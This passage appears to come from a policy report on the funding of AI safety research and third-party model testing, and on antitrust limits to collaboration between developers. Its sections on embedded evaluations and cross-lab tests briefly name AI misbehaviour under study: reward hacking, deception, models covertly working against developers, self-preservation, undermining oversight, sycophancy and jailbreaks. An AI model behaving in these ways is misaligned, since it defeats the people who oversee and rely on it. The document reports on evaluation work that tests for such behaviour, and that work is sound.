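Google DeepMind will contribute scientists to joint research and "will look to" provide access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its biological models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gives the main sums in euros, but this is a misprint for pounds, because the article converts the public share to $134 million, which is the value of £100 million.

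The lab's first tasks are only partly safety research of the kind in the earlier programmes. Detecting an outbreak earlier would limit the damage if someone misused a model to make a pathogen, but it would not make the model safer. The work may also introduce health agencies and drug researchers to the companies' products, so both companies have a commercial reason to take part. Their contribution is therefore less surprising than a gift of the same size for alignment research would be.

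The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee from universities, industry and charities. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government did not name a director, site, start date or spending period for the £100 million. All the sums are still pledges.

### What a credit is worth

The companies' £200 million is mostly an estimate of what their help would cost at the prices they charge. The list price for using a model normally helps pay for training, staff and profit, as well as the machines and electricity that handle each request. Giving a request away costs the developer only what it takes to handle it, unless its machines are full and it has to turn away a paying customer.

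Suppose a developer pledges a lab up to £100 million in credits, and handling requests costs the developer 40p for every £1 of list price. The lab uses £60 million of the credits. Without them, it would have paid for £20 million of that use, so the developer loses £20 million in sales. The other £40 million is extra use, which costs the developer £16 million to provide. The gift therefore costs the developer £36 million, just over a third of the £100 million pledged.

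If the developer's machines were already at capacity, the extra use would displace £40 million of sales to other customers, and the cost would rise to £60 million. The 40p is an invented figure, and the true one for either company could be higher or lower. Whatever the true figure, the words "up to" matter because unused credits cost the company giving them nothing.

The lab can't use the companies' credits to pay biologists or buy freezers, so it will need the public £100 million to make use of them. If it builds its software around one company's models, it may have to keep paying that company after the credits run out. But the companies are also offering access to models that the lab might not be able to buy, and for some experiments that access could be worth more than the credits.

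The chip maker Nvidia has made a similar gift of computing time to British research on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nvidia values the gift at $250 million over five years and will deliver it through its partner cloud companies in the UK. Its cost could be close to that value if it has to pay those companies the market rate, or far lower if they are using spare machines or giving it a large discount.

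### How large are the sums?

Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. At that rate, it spends as much as the entire AI Safety Fund in under nine hours, and as much as the entire Alignment Project in a little over a day. Its pledge to the AI Biosecurity Lab is much larger, at about 1% of a year's expenses, but that figure values the pledge at list price, and the pledge has no stated period.

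The comparison is unfair in one respect, because it leaves out what the companies spend on their own internal safety research. OpenAI describes its internal spending as heavy but gives no figure. Through the programmes covered here, the companies have contributed only small amounts of cash to safety research that others carry out.

Philanthropists have recently moved faster. In 2024 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment research, according to Transformer. Two years later the same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, granted Resolution alone up to $160 million. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the total, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it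 needs.

Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood's grant is $36 million. The grant is worth about as much as the whole Alignment Project.

| Programme or grant | Stated value | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, all donors | $12m | Grants |
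| Alignment Project, all donors | $36m (£27m) | Grants, with some computing credits |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, UK government | $134m (£100m) | Public funding |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to $268m (£200m) | Credits, model access and support |
| Nvidia's donation to UK research | $250m over five years | Computing time |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | $36m | Grant |
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $108m, plus up to $52m | Grant |

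Resolution's firm money alone is three times the size of the Alignment Project. A small organisation can also get more from ordinary fundraising than from the developers' joint fund. FAR.AI, one of the 11 groups in the AI Safety Fund's second round, secured over $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is more than twice what the AI Safety Fund has raised in total.

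### Did public money draw the companies in?

OpenAI has given the fullest account of why it contributed. It argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, and that outside researchers are better placed to explore ideas that don't fit a company's own plans. It chose the Alignment Project because AISI had already brought together funders, started a selection process and gathered many reviewed proposals. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects.

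This is some evidence that public support made it easier for a company to give. Finding and vetting 800 proposals takes a lot of skilled work, and AISI had done most of it before OpenAI announced its grant. That work may have attracted OpenAI more than the public money did. But the explanation comes from OpenAI's announcement of its own grant, and it doesn't establish what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the money.

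Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into the AI Safety Fund, which had no public money, and later backed the publicly co-funded Alignment Project. Google also paid into the AI Safety Fund but is not listed as a funder of the Alignment Project, although it can read whatever the project's researchers publish. Google was the obvious company for public money to attract, so its absence suggests that public money is not a strong attraction in itself.

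OpenAI's known contributions have grown from $1 million in 2024 to $7.5 million and then to £100 million in credits. The government may not be responsible for this growth, because OpenAI's giving without public partners has grown too. Its non-profit gave about $7.6 million in 2024. According to Observer, its foundation planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026 for health, jobs, communities and making society more resilient to AI. Nvidia's $250 million also came without any announced public match.

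The AI Biosecurity Lab is the better case for public money, because the credits need an institution to use them and the government is paying to create one. But OpenAI will provide its help through its own biodefence programme, so British researchers might have received some of it without the lab. The government also did not announce any condition that would cut its £100 million if the companies gave less. A published matching rule would let outsiders see what the companies would lose by giving less.

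### Who chooses the research?

Companies that pay for research into their own products may steer it away from awkward questions. A developer might welcome a better test for biological knowledge but be much less keen on research into whether it should delay its next model. It can have this effect without rejecting any proposals, because researchers who hope for another grant or rely on a company's credits can work out which subjects won't put that support at risk.

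The founders of Resolution decided against joining a developer because they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found that alignment was harder than people hoped. They also thought that safety teams inside the companies had converged on too few ideas. They did not accuse corporate donors of influencing the Alignment Project, which some of them had run.

The usual reply to concerns about donor influence is that donors don't choose the projects. This is fairly convincing for the Alignment Project, because AISI manages the process, outside experts review the proposals, and OpenAI's money went to projects that had already passed that review. OpenAI therefore had little opportunity to influence which projects were chosen, at least in that round.

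The project's leadership is less separate from AI developers. The UK government says the advisory board leads the project. Its members include a scientist from Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, whom the government lists as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformer noted that Kolter was also on OpenAI's board when the project launched. Both members' expertise is useful, and AISI has reviewers and a moderation board assess proposals. But the advisory board could still influence which subjects the project invites people to study, so AISI should publish its conflict-of-interest rules.

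The AI Safety Fund has become less independent of its donors. Meridian, an outside body, originally ran it and separated the companies from the researchers. The Frontier Model Forum now runs it directly, and representatives of the member companies oversee the Forum, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. There is no sign that they interfered with the second round, but the fund has lost the safeguard of an outside administrator.

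Philanthropic money does not remove the problem. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, which gives it a great deal of influence. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that their stake was worth an estimated $500 million and that they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel concerns about a conflict of interest. Resolution expects much more money to reach the field through OpenAI's foundation and a stock-market listing by Anthropic. The value of those donations would depend on the developers' success.

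A mix of public, corporate and philanthropic funders offers some protection, provided that no single funder can stop the work. The AI Biosecurity Lab will find that condition hard to meet, because OpenAI and Anthropic will supply models as well as credits, and a company can withdraw a model faster than a government can replace it. A contract would better protect the lab if it fixed the period of access in advance and prevented a company from ending access because of an unwelcome finding.

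## Who pays for testing frontier models?

When outsiders test a frontier model, the developer usually provides access and someone else pays the testers. Nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission, so access is often worth more to a tester than money, and the developer can attach conditions to that access.

An agreement between OpenAI and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, shows how the costs are divided. Transluce's staff were due to spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026, examining the tests that OpenAI's researchers use to catch a model deceiving people, manipulating them or "reward hacking" (scoring well on a task without properly doing it).

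### One test, step by step

The two organisations first had to agree on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI will let the team use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's own staff. The team can read transcripts from earlier tests and the models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Both sides spent staff time on the negotiation. OpenAI also risks leaks, and it vets each member of the team to limit that risk.

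When testers work inside OpenAI, the company pays for the computing power and provides devices and a workspace. Testers who work from outside a company need model credits instead, which usually cost the developer less than their list price.

Transluce pays for designing the assessment, because it isn't accepting money from OpenAI for the pilot. It can bring some of its own software and tests. Good tests are expensive to write because few people can write them, but a tester can reuse them. If Transluce later assessed another developer, it would start with tools and experience that the OpenAI pilot had helped improve.

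During the six weeks, Transluce pays its staff, and OpenAI's researchers have to spare some time to help them. If the team needs more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes an unreasonable refusal embarrassing but doesn't prevent one.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI must then decide how to respond, and the response may cost far more than the test. A developer that learns of a serious flaw may have to retrain the model or delay its release, losing sales in the meantime. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer testers who find less, even when the testing is free.

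OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise has editorial control, and can tell readers if the redactions affected its conclusions. But it can't publish any results about internal-only models, which the public has no other way to examine.

### Testers paid by taxpayers

In Britain and the United States, taxpayers pay for permanent teams of testers. Britain's AISI tests the most powerful models before their release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. Both rely on developers to provide models voluntarily.

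The British government put an initial £100 million into AISI's predecessor in 2023. In October 2026 it announced another £120 million (about $160 million) for the institute, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. That money is separate from the AI Biosecurity Lab's funding. The new British money is about 16 times CAISI's annual budget, which is reportedly about $10 million, but the comparison is rough because The Straits Times doesn't give a period for the spending.

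It is odd for the British government to pay for testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all American companies. A dangerous model can do harm in any country, so a British test that finds a flaw also protects Americans. Governments can therefore free-ride on each other's testing, much as developers can.

People in the industry have questioned whether CAISI has enough expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). These critics aren't neutral, because some of their companies are planning a body that might do part of the same work. Still, their worry is plausible, since CAISI's reported budget is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses.

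Public funding means that testers' salaries don't depend on pleasing a developer, but a developer that dislikes a finding can still decline to provide its next model. British testers did have access withheld in 2026. The government may also want things from the same companies. It announced the extra money for AISI on the same day as OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges to the AI Biosecurity Lab. There is no evidence that this has softened any of AISI's findings, but a minister who needs a company's credits has a reason to avoid quarrelling with it.

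### Testers the developers choose

Developers also choose their own outside testers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

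Anthropic acted first, and by mid-October six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

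METR is funded by donations. It has said it does not take payment from AI developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. If the same policy covers its work inside Anthropic, donors are paying six people for work that helps Anthropic keep its promise, while Anthropic pays for their equipment.

Anthropic itself pays a second evaluator, the large consulting company Accenture, which will place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things an evaluator needs, which includes holding no equity in the company it evaluates and not depending on it financially.

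A firm can take a company's money without depending on it. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing this one, but a small firm that earned most of its income from a single developer would find it much harder to deliver bad news. Anthropic is still right that a common fund would be better, because even a large consultancy wants its clients to renew their contracts.

OpenAI announced its own evaluators on 16 November. Besides Transluce, they are METR and two research companies:

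- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, meaning a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within the access that OpenAI has agreed to give. A second assessment will test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
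- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's statement that its access is not comparable to an employee's supports him. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to the developer it assesses has a conflict of interest, even if it has refused one offer. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods and disclosures of conflicts, which could help.

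### The price of staying inside

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to work inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so a team that wants to return has some reason to avoid displeasing them. This pressure may be slight for METR, which has a reputation to protect and works inside both companies. It would be stronger for a new organisation that works inside only one.

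In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant power over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. CNA reported that Anthropic's eventual terms set three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is in the third, with similar publishing rights and access like an employee's.

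SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test for the AI Safety Fund, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. A trial period could be sensible because the material is dangerous, but it also means SecureBio is seeking better terms from the company whose work it is judging.

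Apollo Research has negotiated a different compromise with OpenAI, which may ask it to redact confidential evidence but can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

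That right is valuable, but it gives readers less information than the evidence would. If an employee tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant. Readers can't tell whether the missing fact was a serious failure or a minor misunderstanding, so they may assume the worst or ignore it.

Competing developers can save money by using the same testers, who don't have to relearn the work at each company and can compare what they find. The drawback is that one tester's mistake can affect several developers, as happened in 2026 when tests that several of them ran with the same private firm, Irregular, went wrong.

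### When rivals test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic did not pay each other for the tests they ran on each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each company paid its own researchers and gave the other access through its ordinary programming interface, relaxing some external safeguards so that they would not interfere with the tests. Both published their results in August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Its researchers looked for flattery, willingness to help with harmful requests, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. They found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model from either company except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

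In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than OpenAI's o3 on some jailbreak tests. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but made more mistakes. Neither result is clearly better, since refusing to answer makes an assistant less useful and invented answers may do harm.

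The comparison had serious limits. Each company knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on those models, so the two sets of results did not compare the models fairly. The models were also already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a release. The exercise did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched by the time the companies published.

It did show that competitors could exchange access and publish findings that were awkward for both. Rivals also have the skills that governments often struggle to hire. A rival does not depend on the company it tests, but it gains customers if that company looks bad. But both companies know that a harsh report may bring a harsh reply, so they may go easy on each other. An outside referee could check the tests, though somebody would have to pay the referee.

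The companies described the exercise as a pilot, and it has not become a routine part of releasing a model. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Testing at that stage would be more useful for safety than testing released models, but it would also reveal each company's upcoming products to its rivals.

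### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A permanent body could spare the companies from negotiating every test separately. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

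Hassabis wrote that funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", to pay for talented staff and for computing on the scale that testing requires. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. The order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same events by Li Jia (李佳), adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three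 companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

The three companies are now planning a body without government oversight, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been reported by early December. Most public information about the plan comes from The Information's unnamed sources, and OpenAI has confirmed only that the companies are working together.

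Li gives the fullest list of SAFA's possible jobs: supporting outside testing before release, writing rules for reporting safety incidents, spelling out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accrediting auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some wanted it to add to the tests CAISI already runs, but they had not settled how the two would divide the work.

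The companies would probably have to pay much more for a SAFA that tests models than for one that only writes standards. Writing standards takes a modest staff and some meetings, while testing also requires specialists in biology, computer security and model behaviour, and enough computing power to run thousands of trials on each new model. Hassabis clearly had a testing body in mind.

The planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open-source models in the first round of assessments. SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety and argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and wants other companies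 to have a say in the rules.

His complaint is stronger if SAFA's standards become a condition of doing business. Large developers can afford a test that costs several million dollars, but small ones may not. SAFA could reduce this problem by charging members in proportion to their revenue and testing small developers for free. But free testing would not give small developers a say in the rules, and the three founders have not decided how membership will work.

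FINRA is an imperfect model because the law gives it powers that SAFA would lack. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and their fees pay for most of its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. SAFA's enforcement powers remain unclear, and without similar legal backing, it could lose both funding and access from a member that disliked a result.

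Some candidates for SAFA's top posts also have other roles in this small field. They include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The planners presumably thought of them because both know a great deal about testing. Li notes that the group had not yet formally approached everyone on the list. If SAFA accredits auditors, it will need a rule that keeps the head of a testing organisation out of decisions about that organisation and its competitors.

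### Cash, access and independence

Developers have not pooled money with a government to test their own models under any of these arrangements. The AI Safety Fund paid for some tests but had no government money, and the Alignment Project pays for research rather than for testing its donors' products before release. Developers have contributed model access, computing power and staff time to testing, and have sometimes hired evaluators themselves.

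| Arrangement | Who pays the testers | What the developer provides | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | Voluntary access | The developer can refuse access to its next model |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, from its own funds | Access, computing and workspace | OpenAI controls access and can request redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Payment and access | Accenture may want another contract |
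| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other | Each company pays its own staff | Access to released models | Rivalry, or fear of a harsh reply |
| SAFA, as planned | Probably mostly developers | Not yet settled | Its founders are among the companies it would assess |

The stalled public-private version of SAFA might have been the first real case of co-funded testing, although nobody has said how much the government would have paid. The industry-only version may still lead rivals to share the cost, which would be evidence that they will pay without public money, as they did with the AI Safety Fund. They might do so because they fear that governments will otherwise write stricter rules.

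Paying independent evaluators would cost the companies very little. Suppose an evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, and each of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum has a permanent team of six evaluators. The teams would cost $14.4 million a year, or $2.4 million for each company, which is about 0.02% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. If public funding matched the companies' contributions one to one, each company would pay $1.2 million. The $400,000 figure is invented, but the companies could easily afford five times as much.

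Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The six companies would need 36 evaluators with rare skills, many of whom could earn more by working for a developer. The companies would also have to let people they had not chosen see unreleased models and internal records. Both are harder to arrange than a payment of $2.4 million, and a government can't solve either problem with a matching grant alone.

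A common fund would still be worth having. It could pay evaluators a fixed amount before anyone knew the results, and assign them to developers so that no developer picked its own. This would cost little and remove the incentive to please a paying client. If the government contributed money, it would have a reason to insist on those terms and a role in the fund that let it enforce them.

The fund would work only if companies accepted the evaluators it sent. Members could guarantee access by contract, as the AI Biosecurity Lab's backers could, and let an independent referee settle disputes over redactions. Some governments are turning to legal requirements instead. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes plans for compulsory independent evaluation of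 frontier models. Until such rules apply, a developer that contributes only access can withdraw its whole contribution by refusing evaluators.

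## Does competition law allow developers to collaborate on safety?

Developers can probably share tests and warnings legally, as long as each company decides for itself what to sell and when. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

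Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves ("per se") because they nearly always harm customers. Price fixing, dividing up a market and limiting output are the usual examples, and good motives are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that delays its own model over safety concerns does not violate it, even if a rival notices and does the same.

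The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, and state attorneys general and customers can also sue. A customer who wins can normally recover three times the loss, so even a small risk of losing is expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### What the research statutes protect

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, after supporters argued that fear of antitrust lawsuits was holding back American technology. In 1993 Congress extended the act to joint production.

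Under the amended Act, courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the venture notifies the Justice Department and the FTC, its members can limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. A venture that wins in court may also recover its legal fees.

Single damages can change a company's decision. Suppose a shared testing programme would save a developer $5 million, and its lawyers see a 0.5% chance that a court will find it caused customers $500 million of losses. With triple damages the expected cost is $7.5 million, so the developer stays out. With single damages it is $2.5 million, so the developer joins. If the chance of losing were 2%, even single damages would cost $10 million on average and the developer would stay out. (All these figures are invented.)

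The Act still leaves members exposed to lawsuits. It doesn't protect agreements to divide a market or restrict how members market and distribute their products, or exchanges of prices, costs or sales figures that the venture doesn't reasonably need. Felstead notes that the Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to people making or performing "a contract", so an informal arrangement may not qualify. He thinks the Act would probably cover joint red-teaming and shared benchmarks, but may not cover an agreement to pause development.

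### Five activities, from safest to riskiest

| Activity | Legal risk in the US | What the risk mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a test method | Very low | Whether companies stay free to use other methods |
| Pooling incident data | Low | Whether the data reveal prices, customers or launch dates |
| Testing unreleased models together | Moderate | Who sees the results |
| Refusing benefits to non-members | Low to high | Whether companies need the benefit to compete |
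| Agreeing to delay a release | Very high | Whether the companies chose the delay or the law required it |

A company that publishes a test method lets its rivals use it and asks for nothing in return. Newcomers can use the method too, which makes competing cheaper for them.

Pooling incident data resembles sharing warnings about cyber attacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of such warnings was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical details, such as the signature of an attack, but not prices, output or business plans. An incident report that warns of a jailbreak fits that description fairly well, unless it also reveals when the company will release a repaired model.

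Sending the data through an intermediary, such as the Frontier Model Forum, doesn't remove the risk. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room rates through shared pricing software. The hotels allegedly knew their competitors were also supplying private data, which the court considered important. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts this with a 2025 decision in which another appeals court rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas. Room rates are much more sensitive than jailbreaks, but a safety body should still control what its members send.

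Testing a rival's unreleased models is legally riskier than testing its released ones, because a company that learns its rival is six months behind may compete less hard. Developers could reduce this risk by using outside testers or by keeping their own testers separate from the people who plan products.

If members jointly refuse a benefit to outsiders, a court may treat the refusal as a group boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. It reserved that treatment for groups with market power or exclusive control of something competitors need. A programme could therefore probably give its members a test report a month before outsiders, but it would run a much greater risk if it denied outsiders a safety certificate that banks and hospitals required before buying a model.

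An agreement to delay a release carries the highest risk because it limits output. Felstead examines four versions of a pause from a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

- Each developer pauses by its own choice, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
- Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a danger test. A court could well find this illegal per se.
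- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if a rival's model fails. One company's failure still halts another's work, but an independent auditor using objective tests gives the developers an argument for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause, and obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The rule of reason might not protect a pause either, because the argument for a coordinated slowdown resembles one that the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society had barred its members from competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected that defence because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good, so companies cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

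### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four paid subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow AI development. That day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but their complaint says rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

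The plaintiffs will have to show that public expressions of support amounted to an agreement, which is difficult unless they find private messages that went further. They must also show that they lost something. In another 2026 case, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Subscribers who say they missed out on a better chatbot may face the same problem.

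Even a weak case costs money to defend, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing safety with their rivals.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

Felstead's 2025 paper suggests amending the cooperative research statute to add a safe harbour, a rule that would protect safety pauses meeting certain conditions. The companies would have to link the pause to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and agree on it through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

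This amendment may not be enough. It would bring pauses under the rule of reason, but the statute requires courts to consider factors "affecting competition", and *Professional Engineers* suggests that preventing a disaster isn't one of them. Congress would also need to allow courts to count the safety benefit.

Felstead's second model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier models. Its draft would still let the Justice Department and the FTC seek a court order against conduct that harms competition.

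The 2015 Act has an uncertain future. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress had extended it only until 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives voted to keep it until 2035 as part of a defence bill, but the Senate had not passed its own version. A narrower exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyber attacks and Chinese espionage is reportedly also in a defence bill (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

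The agencies could act without Congress. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) urges them to reissue the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they published in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines had "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to do harm. One covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them, and another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Neither would help much if most of the leading developers took part, so AI safety would need its own safety zone.

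Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says how it may respond to a specific plan. A review would suit a testing programme with a written contract, but it would be less useful in an emergency, when companies might need an answer within days.

The most common view among the unnamed panel of antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was opposition to an exemption from antitrust law but support for agency guidance. One panellist pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

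OpenAI doesn't think it needs a waiver to talk about safety. Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". These positions may be compatible if Lehane meant exchanging warnings and Amodei also meant discussing the pace of development. An exemption for sharing information would mainly reassure companies about conduct that is probably legal already. The legal obstacle is to agreements about pace, and exempting those could also do the most harm to customers.

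### Would safety rules protect the leading companies?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is wary of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said on 15 September, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He did not name Anthropic and said this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez of Cohere also objects to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

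The worry is reasonable. A slowdown that binds only the leading developers gives everyone else time to catch up, so the leaders have a commercial reason to want rules that also bind their challengers. The leaders can spread compliance costs over far more customers than their challengers can. An exemption from competition law would let them discuss the rules with less fear of being sued.

But a rule that protects the leaders can also prevent a disaster, so a commercial motive doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary. A rule that left out the challengers might achieve little, because the danger could come from their models. Ferguson's objection is also much weaker against shared tests that anyone can use for free, since these lower the cost of entering the market.

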